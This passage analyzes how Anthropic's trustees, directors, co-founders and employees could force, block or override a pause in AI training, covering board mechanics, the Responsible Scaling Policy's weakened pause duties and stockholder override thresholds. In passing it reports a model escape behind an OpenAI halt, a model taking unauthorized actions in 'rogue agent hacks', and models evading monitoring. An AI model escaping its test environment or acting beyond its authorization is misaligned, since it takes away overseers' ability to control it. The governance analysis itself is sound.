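If the chief executive refused to comply, the same four directors could dismiss him. But he would remain a director, because the Trust does not fill his seat and the co-founders' votes can keep him in it. His sister would also remain chair unless the directors replaced her.

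His successor would need the cooperation of the staff and probably of the other five co-founders, whom Popular AI names as Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. OpenAI's directors underestimated this problem in 2023. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, and the board gave in.

A new chief executive facing a hostile staff could carry out a pause more easily than most other plans, because keeping a training run switched off takes very few people, while releasing a model takes hundreds. If half the researchers resigned in protest, development at Anthropic would slow down further. But they could rebuild the same model at another company, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Directors who cared about the risk to the public, and not only about Anthropic's part in it, would have to take that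 threat seriously, and it could persuade them to accept a narrower pause than the one they had voted for.

Appointing a new chief executive would have one advantage over a board resolution, because the safety policy gives the chief executive a large part in deciding whether development may proceed. A successor who agreed with the directors could keep the pause going through the company's ordinary procedures, without asking the board to vote on each new training run.

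### Where time would be lost

Suppose a trustee learns of alarming behavior in a model still in training. The trustee can call a director the same day, because giving advice requires no formal decision by the Trust. How soon any pause follows depends on how much resistance there is.

| Step | What could hold it up |
| --- | --- |
| A trustee persuades the Trust-elected directors | They need evidence, much of which management holds |
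| The directors call a board meeting | The bylaws determine who may call one and how much notice the others must have |
| The board votes | All four must attend and agree |
| Managers stop the run | They may dispute what the order covers |
| The trustees replace a director who won't support a pause | They must find a successor |
| The board replaces a chief executive who won't comply | It must find someone to run the company, at least temporarily |

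If four directors agreed and the chief executive were willing to obey, the first four steps might take a few days. That would be fast enough to affect a large training run, which can last weeks or months. It would have been far too slow for the escape that led to OpenAI's September halt.

Removing a director could also be quick. As the only holder of Class T stock, the Trust can ordinarily act by written consent, without calling a stockholders' meeting, unless the charter forbids it. Recruiting new directors would take longer. The trustees have been slow to fill seats even without a dispute, and a candidate who expected a fight with the chief executive would probably hesitate more than most. The trustees could shorten the delay by keeping a list of people who had already agreed to serve at short notice.

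The board could likewise vote quickly to dismiss a chief executive, but finding a successor would be slow. An interim appointment would save time, but an insider might share the old chief executive's views, and an outsider would have to learn, during a crisis, how the company works.

Training continues in the meantime unless someone stops it, so a slow decision favors whoever wants to carry on. The directors could reduce that advantage by first voting for a short hold, perhaps of a week, while they examined the evidence. The four would still need to win that vote, but a week's hold would cost much less than an open-ended halt, and a hesitant director would find it easier to support. It would also fit well with the duty to make an informed decision.

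The September charter entitled the Trust to advance warning of a few actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. loops thought the purpose was to let the Trust try to prevent these actions through its directors. But the company can continue a training run internally without transferring a model or doing anything else that would trigger a warning.

### The safety and risk committee

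A concern about a model would most naturally reach Anthropic's directors through the board's safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists the committee's members in October 2026 as Narasimhan and Liddell. Both hold Trust seats, so the committee then included no executives and no one from the co-founders' side of the board.

The committee's known role is to help the board oversee model safety and security. Sharma describes a process in which Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, a group that looks for dangerous abilities in the company's models, analyzes each model before release for skills that could help cyberattackers. Based on the results, the company may delay the release, restrict access or keep the model from general use. Managers, rather than the committee, run this process and decide each case. The review also comes late for a danger that appears during training.

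Neither member has a background in AI research. Liddell came from corporate finance and later worked in the Trump White House. Narasimhan is a physician and drug company executive, and Anthropic credits him with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. That experience may be relevant to a pause, because drug companies test products in stages and regularly abandon expensive ones when the safety data are bad. Daniela Amodei, welcoming him to the board, praised his record of getting powerful technology to people "safely and at scale," but that praise doesn't show whether he is more inclined to complete such tests or to stop them.

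Two members without any power to halt work can still question the engineers, ask for an outside assessment and bring the full board a proposal ready for a vote. Hastings, as the lead independent director, could help organize the directors who don't work for the company. He, Narasimhan and Liddell could also agree on a position before management knew there was a dispute.

The board could also make the committee much stronger by passing a resolution that authorizes it to suspend a training run until the full board met. Delaware law allows directors to delegate most of their powers to a committee, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can already halt releases. A similar power over training at Anthropic would let two people act within hours. It would work best if the directors granted it before any dispute began, while the chief executive might still support it. With six directors on the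 board, the Trust's three would need at least one more vote to pass the resolution.

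## What Anthropic's safety policy says about pausing

Trustees who want to stop a model have a stronger case if the company has already promised to stop in the same circumstances. Anthropic made such a promise in 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped it in February 2026. The replacement policy requires Anthropic to delay development in only two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. As of December 2, the newest version was 3.4, which took effect on July 8 (Anthropic, 2026).

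### The original promise

Anthropic modeled its 2023 policy on biosafety levels, the graded precautions that laboratories take with dangerous germs. It defined AI Safety Levels, which set out the safeguards required for models with certain abilities. For example, if tests showed that a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic needed the matching safeguards before it went further. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, it would have to pause training. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

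This duty applied regardless of what competitors did, except in an extreme emergency. Anthropic's example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In that case, Anthropic might substantially loosen its restrictions after consulting governments.

Anthropic kept the promise in its October 2024 rewrite of the policy and repeated it at the start of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Under the policy, if a model in training became as capable as one that needed the stronger "ASL-3" security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was ready.

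The 2024 rewrite also gave Anthropic more ways to avoid a halt. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could approve quicker temporary measures if these gave the same level of assurance. Under a footnote, Anthropic might also lower its own requirements if competitors reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because it would then be adding little to the risk. It would still have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Sixteen months later, Anthropic made this reasoning central to the policy.

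Anthropic also gave itself more discretion in deciding whether a model had reached a threshold. Under the 2023 policy, the board approved specific tests in advance. From October 2024, staff instead had to argue that a model was still far enough from the threshold, and had to do a full assessment every six months rather than every three. After a year of using the policy, Anthropic said it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its compliance.

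Anyone can check whether a model passed a test that the board chose beforehand, but a trustee who doubts that a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold has to dispute the judgment of the experts who tested it. More flexible tests may well be better, though, since a fixed list goes out of date quickly.

Anthropic could also make a pause less likely without changing its promise to pause, by lowering the security standard it had to meet. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, so they added little to the risk. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 rules.

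### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, replaced the promise with a set of plans for Anthropic and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out the plans regardless of what its competitors do, but it does not commit to following the recommendations on its own. It also publishes safety goals in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap," but missing one doesn't trigger a pause.

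Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all showed restraint, but anyone who does so alone loses out. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that the danger to society depends on what AI developers do collectively. If a careful developer stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-founder, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," a remark repeated in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

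The argument depends on the predictions that competitors would keep going and that the world would be less safe with Anthropic behind them. Anthropic conceded in the policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. OpenAI's pauses that summer and autumn showed that at least one major competitor would sometimes stop. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead "accelerates the field." If so, a pause at Anthropic might slow its competitors somewhat, because they would have less to catch up with. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's lead encourages others to race toward superintelligence, and that its safety practices are too weak to make up for that.

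Other critics were angry that Anthropic had broken its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay by an Anthropic employee, defended the rewrite by pointing out that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. The essay conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast," as Odysseus did to resist the Sirens, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told them on more than a dozen occasions that the policy did bind the company in this way. The commenter said these employees had contrasted the policy with vaguer promises about not advancing AI and had invited them to hold the company to it.

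The employee is right that Anthropic's board could change the policy at any time. But the commenter's evidence suggests that people relied on the promise as if it were fixed. Trustees who did the same would also have been mistaken.

On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult." Under the old rules, crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic therefore removed its promise to pause as the old rules were becoming harder to satisfy, though this does not prove that it rewrote the policy to escape the requirement.

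### When Anthropic must delay now

The current duties to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their effect on AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress doubles, automation is a plausible main cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

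| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
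| A competitor has adopted a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Suppose Anthropic and one competitor with weak safeguards were both about to build a highly capable model. Anthropic would have no clear lead, and not all of its competitors would be careful, so trustees who wanted a pause would find no rule in the policy that required one. Anthropic justified rewriting the policy by citing the danger of this kind of race.

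A model that could help design a new biological weapon wouldn't trigger a delay either, unless it also met the test for automating research. Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against such misuse and extend them to more cases. Under the old policy, failing to secure such a model could have stopped training.

Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding test because it means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, the gain in one year would have to be 9 × 9 = 81.

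In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that AI's contribution counts only if total progress speeds up. Suppose progress without AI's help had slowed to a threefold gain a year, and AI tools brought it back to ninefold. The tools would have doubled the rate, since a ninefold gain equals two threefold gains in a row, but Anthropic would not count this because progress would be no faster than before. It explained that it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress gives less reason to expect. The choice is defensible, but it means AI could do much of the work of building its successor without triggering any duty to delay.

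People with access to Anthropic's evidence find it hard to measure how much AI is speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, reports that much of Anthropic's confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Trustees who believed that Anthropic had crossed the threshold could therefore expect well-informed people to disagree with them.

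The policy leaves most of these decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who then inform the board and the trustees. The officer also interprets the policy in unclear cases.

### The trustees' power to withhold approval

Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and whether their benefits justify those dangers. The trustees have a direct say in one case, when a decision to go ahead rests in major part on "marginal risk," the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Both the board and the Trust must then approve the report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes this requirement as part of version 3.0, so Anthropic introduced it in the same rewrite that removed the promise to pause.

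This requirement is the closest the trustees come to being able to stop a model themselves, without going through the directors. If they refused to approve a report, Anthropic could not justify continuing by pointing to its competitors without breaking its own policy. The requirement also applies when the trustees are most likely to want a say, because a company that uses this argument to justify a dangerous model is admitting that the overall danger is high.

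But management could get around a refusal in several ways. It could rewrite the report to argue that the model is acceptably safe in its own right, so that the trustees' approval would no longer be needed. The policy doesn't specify who decides whether marginal risk played a "major role," so the Responsible Scaling Officer would probably decide. The board could also change the policy to remove the approval requirement.

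The timing of Risk Reports further weakens the Trust's power to refuse approval. Anthropic does not publish a report with each new model, and a report mostly covers models that are already in use. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, it must analyze that model separately, but the policy requires the Trust's approval only for Risk Reports. By the time the trustees could refuse, customers might have been using the model for months. A refusal could still affect whether Anthropic withdrew the model or built a more powerful one.

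### Consultation, approval and veto

The trustees have less power over changes to the policy itself. Since 2023, the board has had to consult them before approving a change but has not needed their agreement. Their right to approve certain Risk Reports is separate.

Suppose management proposes to delete the duty to delay when Anthropic has a clear lead. What the trustees could do about it would depend on which of these rights they had:

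| The trustees' right | If they object | If they don't respond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consultation | The board can delete the duty anyway | The board can delete it once it has consulted them |
| Approval | The duty stays | The duty stays |
| Veto | The duty stays | The duty goes when their time to object runs out |

The trustees have only the right in the first row, consultation, which lets them try to persuade the board. The policy does not set a minimum period for consulting them or require Anthropic to publish their advice, and Anthropic may release a new version of the policy on the day it takes effect. A right to approve changes would protect the trustees best in a hurried or confusing dispute, because management would have to persuade them before anything changed. With a right to veto changes, they would have to notice the proposal, understand it and act in time.

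The directors they elect give the trustees a better defense, because the board must approve every change. Four Trust-elected directors could defeat the proposal. If one of the Trust's seats were empty, the other three could still tie the vote. A tie would preserve the duty unless the chief executive could break it.

Creating a stricter pause rule would be harder. Under the policy, only the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board then votes on them. Directors could tell the chief executive to draft a new rule, but if he didn't want one, they would first have to win the kind of vote needed to force a pause.

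The trustees had a right to be consulted on the February 2026 rewrite, but neither the policy's changelog nor Anthropic's notes on the update record what they advised or how the directors voted. Chris Liddell joined the board that month. If he joined before the vote, Trust-elected directors held three of the six occupied seats and might have been able to block the rewrite. The Trust did not prevent this change, the largest weakening of the pause rules so far, whether because the trustees agreed with it or because they could not stop it.

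Two months later, in April 2026, version 3.2 of the policy let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, and committed Anthropic to briefing the Trust regularly. These changes could help trustees make a case against a model, but the board could still change the policy after consulting them.

### Pauses that no rule required

Anthropic has paused since the rewrite, although the policy did not require it to. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It also promised in the policy to "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

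Anthropic used that freedom in the summer. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents came to light in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. Anthropic's position in August had been that its safeguards would make it unnecessary to pause its most capable models, so the disclosure showed that it was more willing to pause than its public statements suggested.

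On November 30, eleven days after the stock market listing, Dario Amodei announced another pause. Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to better protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. It was also moving more than 100 people from its model-building teams to safety and security work. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision.

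These pauses count against Mowshowitz's reading of the October prospectus, that Anthropic will never slow down by itself. But management chose to pause and decides when the pauses end. If investors pressed for training to start before the new security was ready, the trustees could not cite a rule requiring the company to wait. They could cite Amodei's public reasons for the delay and ask the directors whether the company had done what he said it needed to do.

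### Slowing down together

Anthropic is more willing to accept limits that also apply to its competitors. When it called for a pause in June 2026, it argued that no single company could manage the problem, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic AI Pause Sparks Alarm*. Amodei argued in November that stopping AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He still wanted the industry to slow down, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

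Amodei proposed laws that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). This is close to the promise Anthropic dropped in February, except that the government would impose it on everyone. Amodei also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own, which would briefly pause one kind of internal use.

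OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that companies could adopt "common limits" on how capable their models could become without waiting for a law. A company would not pass a limit until it could understand and monitor AI well enough. He proposed basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss generally means a more capable model.

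Kaplan (2026) answered for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's loss figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but argued that loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss leaves out what a model later gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports his figures for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

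Kaplan also warned that companies could make their loss look worse without making their models weaker, or could respond to the limit by doing more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. He recommended also tracking models' abilities once all their training is finished, their skill at evading monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

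These objections are reasonable, and Anthropic has begun to publish relevant data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of its research AI performs, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company also plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). But even if companies agree on what to measure, it could take them much longer to agree on where to stop.

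A joint limit would help the trustees even if Anthropic never wrote it into its own policy. Anthropic already has to delay a highly capable model if it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have contained the risk and it has not yet matched them. Such evidence would be hard to get at present. If competitors shared their measurements and let outside evaluators check their safeguards, the trustees might be able to show that the duty to delay applied.

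## How the Trust can be amended, overridden or ended

All the trustees' powers over a pause, including electing directors and withholding approval of a Risk Report, come from documents that other people can change. A chief executive who lost a board vote on a pause could try to win over a director or take away the Trust's power to elect directors.

### The three original routes

In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to make a major change to the Trust:

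1. The trustees and the stockholders both agree to it.
2. The trustees and the directors both agree to it, but only before the Trust gains the power to elect a majority of the board.
3. A supermajority of stockholders agrees to it, whatever the trustees think.

Only the third route is an override, because the others require the trustees' consent. The same routes applied to the trust agreement, the charter and the main contracts between the Trust and the company. This should give the trustees some protection, since opponents who lacked the votes to change one document would not find another easier to change.

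The second route closed in November 2024, when the Trust gained the right to elect three of the five directors. If it had stayed open, trustees who had chosen most of the board could have asked those directors to enlarge the Trust's powers without a stockholder vote. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic described agreement between the trustees and the board as a normal way to make adjustments, but did not say that this option would expire.

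### Why stockholders can act alone

Anthropic wanted the Trust to withstand "end runs" when the stakes were high. It also thought a company rarely gets such a new structure right on the first try, so it included the stockholder override in case it had made a mistake. The trustees choose their own successors and own no stock. Without an override, stockholders could do little if the trustees stopped filling board seats or began using their power for their own purposes.

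Anthropic made the required supermajority grow over time because it expected to have fewer mistakes to correct as it gained experience with the Trust. It also thought that letting stockholders undo the Trust easily would become more dangerous as its models became more powerful.

Fortune (2026) calls the override a "kill switch" in its report on an academic paper comparing Anthropic with OpenAI. According to the paper, Anthropic's structure is the better of the two because a supermajority of investors can end the Trust. OpenAI's equivalent limits are in its October 2025 agreement with state attorneys general, so OpenAI would have to ask public officials to loosen them. None of the three routes at Anthropic involves a public official.

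The paper's argument makes sense for most disputes, because investors are more willing to invest in an unusual company if they can remove bad trustees. But a long pause is the decision most likely to make investors want to remove good trustees, because stockholders would bear much of the cost, while most of the people the pause protected would own no Anthropic stock.

### The 75% and 85% thresholds

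Anthropic did not say in 2023 how large the supermajority had to be. In June 2024, AI Lab Watch found figures in the company's charter, which it had obtained from the State of Delaware. To change the Trust's rights under the charter, stockholders had to reach a "Transfer Approval Threshold," either through one combined vote or through separate votes by three groups, all of which had to agree.

| Who votes | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
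| --- | --- | --- |
| **Combined vote:** all stock with general voting rights | 75% | 85% |
| **Separate votes:** the founders' voting common stock | More than 50% | 75% |
| Series A preferred stock, from the first large investment round | More than 50% | 50% |
| All other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | 75% |

The charter scheduled the increase for one year after the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. The March 2025 version kept the same thresholds.

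AI Lab Watch thought that if these were the supermajorities Anthropic had announced, the announcement was "odd and misleading." The announcement and the charter differ in at least two ways. Anthropic had written of "sufficiently large supermajorities," but until November 2025 three simple majorities would have been enough. It had also written that the requirement would increase as the Trust's power phased in, but under the charter it rose only a year after the phase-in ended, so for that year the Trust had its full power to elect directors but only the weaker protection.

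The separate votes gave the founders a veto. If the seven co-founders held roughly equal amounts of stock, as they did at the listing, four of them had to agree before November 2025 and six afterward. The combined vote did not guarantee them a veto. But anyone with more than 15% of the general votes could block an 85% combined vote, and the co-founders together may have held about that much even before receiving the Class F share.

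Changes to these parts of the charter also needed approval from at least 75% of the board. On a five-member board, that meant four directors, including at least two of the Trust's three. On a seven-member board, it would mean six directors, including at least three of the Trust's four. AI Lab Watch thought the rule would protect the Trust very well against changes to the charter, but noted that it might not do so against changes to the trust agreement.

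### Which shares counted

Under the charter, the combined vote included only stock that could vote on general matters. It excluded non-voting preferred stock and any votes belonging to the Class T shares. The Trust therefore had no vote on its own removal, and neither did Amazon or Google, which held no voting stock.

Under this rule, the decision to force a change belonged to the founders, the venture capital funds and other holders of voting stock. Amazon and Google would have had a great deal of influence if every share had counted in proportion to its value. AI Lab Watch pointed out that the protection depended on who held the voting stock and on how Anthropic could create or transfer votes.

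The thresholds also applied to all outstanding votes, not just votes cast, so not voting had the same effect as voting no. Anyone campaigning to end the Trust also had to win votes from stockholders who don't usually vote.

### Where the override is

In October 2026, loops read Anthropic's charter, which the company had amended the month before, and found no way for other stockholders to override the Trust. Even converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent. loops concluded that any means of dismantling the Trust had to be in the Trust's own rules, meaning the unpublished trust agreement. This was an inference, but Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the trust agreement allows an override, which supports it.

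In 2024, AI Lab Watch noticed a related apparent conflict in Anthropic's charter. One article let a large enough vote change the Trust's rights, but another seemed to prevent Anthropic from weakening the Trust as long as the Class T stock existed. AI Lab Watch said this reading "seems crazy," suspected a misunderstanding and did not pursue it.

Under Delaware law, if a charter amendment would damage the special rights of one class of stock, the holders of that class get a separate vote on it, and the charter cannot take that vote away. The Trust owns all the Class T stock, so it could block such an amendment. Anthropic therefore probably needed both the 85% vote and the Trust's consent when it amended the charter.

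In that case, 85% was the threshold for a true override only if the trust agreement used the same figure. It probably did, since Morley and colleagues describe a "single, harmonized set of processes" for all the documents, but the published charter doesn't prove it.

Stockholders might also have been able to use the two documents together. A supermajority would first amend the trust agreement to replace the trustees or tell them how to vote. The Trust would then give the consent that the charter required. The Trust could therefore rely on its veto over the charter only to the extent that the trust agreement protected the trustees.

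### The argument that the Trust may be powerless

The 2024 essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, published before AI Lab Watch found the thresholds, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. Anthropic had therefore not shown that the Trust could do anything its stockholders disliked.

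One reader replied that legal and political limits on a power don't make the power disappear. Another, who agreed with the essay, answered that investors "hold an axe over the Trust." In the second reader's view, the trustees might improve the board slightly or resign loudly in protest, but they could not win against investors on anything important.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay argued that pausing development for months or years would amount to leaving the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. The commenter assumed that Google and Amazon had more power over such a decision than the trustees or employees, reasoning that the two companies would not have invested otherwise.

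Someone replied that the investors might have considered a long pause unlikely. Venture capitalists often accept a real chance of losing everything if the expected return is high enough. This is the better explanation, because Amazon and Google turned out to have invested billions of dollars without a general vote, which the first commenter thought they must have.

The essay was wrong to the extent that it implied a few large investors could easily remove the Trust. By November 2025, the published threshold was 85% of the votes, and the two investors people worried about most could not cast any. But the essay's complaint about secrecy was still fair more than two years later. On October 22, 2026, four days before Anthropic published its prospectus, Bilanz described the Trust's rules as undisclosed. Earlier that month, loops had asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and guessed that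 it might do so as part of the listing.

The secrecy of the trust agreement mattered most to people outside Anthropic. The trustees and Anthropic's lawyers could read the agreement and see how secure the Trust was, but an engineer deciding whether to join the company, or a legislator deciding whether to rely on its promises, could not.

### What the listing changed

The old thresholds could not carry over unchanged after the listing, because two of the three separate votes belonged to holders of preferred stock and Anthropic's five current classes of stock are all common.

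Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the founders can now overrule the Trust "with the employees." The employees' votes come from Class E stock, which Anthropic issues to them but not to the co-founders. The co-founders therefore could not make up for missing employee votes if the two groups voted separately.

The override Anthropic announced in 2023 protected stockholders in general from the trustees. On Mowshowitz's reading, the new one belongs to the people who run the company and build its models, who can use it without help from outside investors. That makes it less likely that someone will end the Trust purely for financial reasons, but more likely that the people able to end it will be its opponents in a dispute over a pause.

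Neither Mowshowitz's summary nor the cover of the prospectus gives the share of employees who would have to agree, or any waiting period before the change took effect. Stokel-Walker calls changing the structure "wickedly tricky" because it needs substantial agreement from several parties. That suggests the co-founders would need more than a routine vote, but substantial agreement could mean a bare majority of employees or nearly all of them.

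Anthropic also planned for a future without the Class T share. According to KSL, the prospectus says such provisions are meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change." If the share passed to someone with no duty to Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose, so they could lawfully vote for a pause. But no one choosing the directors would have a duty to that purpose.

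Once the Trust had lost its seats, Anthropic might also give up its public benefit purpose. By default, Delaware lets a company drop its public benefit status if the board and a majority of the voting stock approve, though a charter can require more. The co-founders could by then supply the stockholder majority by themselves.

### Whether the trustees agreed to the new rules

The Trust, or at least one of its directors, probably accepted these changes. Delaware law requires the board to approve a charter amendment before stockholders vote on it. Three of the six directors then serving held Trust seats. If all three had voted against creating the Class F share, the vote would have been tied. Dario Amodei could normally have broken the tie, but he arguably had a conflict of interest because he is a member of the company that received the share.

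The trustees should also have known in advance. Under the charter that AI Lab Watch read in 2024, Anthropic had to give the Trust five days to respond before selling or transferring stock with at least half of the total voting power. loops found a similar rule in the September 2026 charter. Issuing the Class F share would therefore probably have required a warning. (AI Lab Watch had wanted the rule to apply to transfers of as little as 2%, while admitting to not knowing how much trouble that would cause.)

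The trustees could have had good reasons to agree. Public investors were about to buy a lot of stock, and the Class F share kept them from controlling the general vote. The trustees may have thought the co-founders would be better partners than fund managers whose clients want returns. But if they did agree, they accepted an arrangement much more useful for protecting a pause than for forcing one.

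### What 50.1% does to the arithmetic

An example shows how much the Class F share could affect a general vote to override the Trust. It assumes that an 85% combined vote could still end the Trust, which may no longer be true.

The co-founders start with 50.1% of the votes, and the Class A stock has the other 49.9%. To reach the 85% threshold, the co-founders need at least another 34.9% of all votes, which is about 70% of the Class A votes. With a 75% threshold, they would need about half of the Class A votes.

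Nobody could reach either threshold if the co-founders all opposed it, because all the Class A votes together come to 49.9%. One reader of the 2024 essay worried that an activist investor might buy enough shares to abolish the Trust, install managers who cared only about profit, and sell at a higher price. After the listing, that investor could buy every Class A share on the market and still fall far short.

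The co-founders' own Class A stock would count toward the 70%. It is probably about 15% of that class, so they would need around 65% of the Class A votes held by others. If the threshold still applied to all outstanding votes, low turnout would make it harder to reach. If the holders of a fifth of the Class A shares did not vote, the co-founders would need about 87% of the Class A votes cast, including their own.

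In this example, however, the co-founders could end the Trust with the support of less than half the company by value. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund own about a third of the stock and have no general vote. Class A is therefore at most about two-thirds of the equity, and 70% of that is about 47%.

If the co-founders were divided, the result would change, because the Class F votes would follow the split among Class A holders. With full turnout, a proposal to end the Trust that won 85% of the Class A votes would also win 85% of the total. Outside investors could not outvote the co-founders, but they could win if the co-founders failed to reach a decision.

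If the Class F share ended because too few co-founders remained, and the charter still let a large enough general vote end the Trust, the activist investor would become a realistic threat again. Amazon and Google could increase the number of available votes by selling their shares to outside investors.

### How employees might vote

If the co-founders need the employees' support to overrule the Trust, the employees could keep a pause in place by refusing it. Employees also know more about the models than most investors do. An engineer who had watched a model escape its test environment might side with the trustees even if the chief executive did not.

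Employees who believed Anthropic's old promise to pause was binding might be reluctant to abolish the trustees for trying to enforce a similar idea.

The best evidence on the other side is OpenAI's crisis in 2023, when over 90% of the staff backed Sam Altman against the board, enough to meet even an 85% requirement. They also had money at stake, because they expected to sell some of their shares in a deal that the crisis put at risk. Anthropic's employees own stock whose price they can now check every day, and a long pause would probably lower that price.

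The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI's directors gave the staff almost no explanation for dismissing Altman and were not trying to stop a dangerous model. Trustees who published convincing evidence before a vote might do better. They would need to publish it quickly, because managers, unlike the trustees, speak to employees every day.

Managers also influence who votes. They decide whom to hire, and a dispute could lead the employees who most favored a pause to resign. If employees lost their Class E votes when they left, those who wanted to protect the Trust would do better to stay until after the vote than to resign in protest.

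The importance of this would depend on the size of the required majority. The co-founders could ignore nearly half the staff if a simple majority were enough, but at a threshold of 85%, slightly more than 15% of staff could keep the Trust in place. That is plausible, given how many safety researchers and sympathetic colleagues Anthropic employs.

### Whether an override would come in time

Ending the Trust's powers would be only one step toward restarting a paused training run. The company would first have to hold the vote and wait for the result to take effect. Someone would then have to remove or replace the Trust's directors, who would probably keep their seats until that happened. Finally, the new board would have to cancel the pause, unless the chief executive could do so without a board vote.

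A vote that included public investors would take at least about three weeks, and probably two months or more if it were contested. For a vote on something this unusual, federal rules generally require a listed company to file a draft of its voting materials at least ten days before sending them out. Delaware also requires at least ten days' notice of a stockholders' meeting.

A vote by only the co-founders and employees might take much less time. Neither group's special shares trade on the stock market, so the federal rules might not apply. If the charter allowed written consents, people could sign them online within days. A waiting period would help most in this case, because it would give the trustees time to fill an empty board seat, publish their evidence and change the minds of employees who had signed in anger.

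A short pause would usually end before public investors could finish voting, as both of OpenAI's training halts would have. If Anthropic's directors ordered a short pause, opponents would do better to lobby one hesitant director than to campaign against the Trust.

Longer pauses, such as the delay of at least six weeks that Dario Amodei announced in November, are easier to override. If the trustees had forced such a delay against the co-founders' wishes, a vote by founders and employees could probably have ended it early. A pause meant to last until researchers solved a hard scientific problem might last years, which would leave time for any kind of override.

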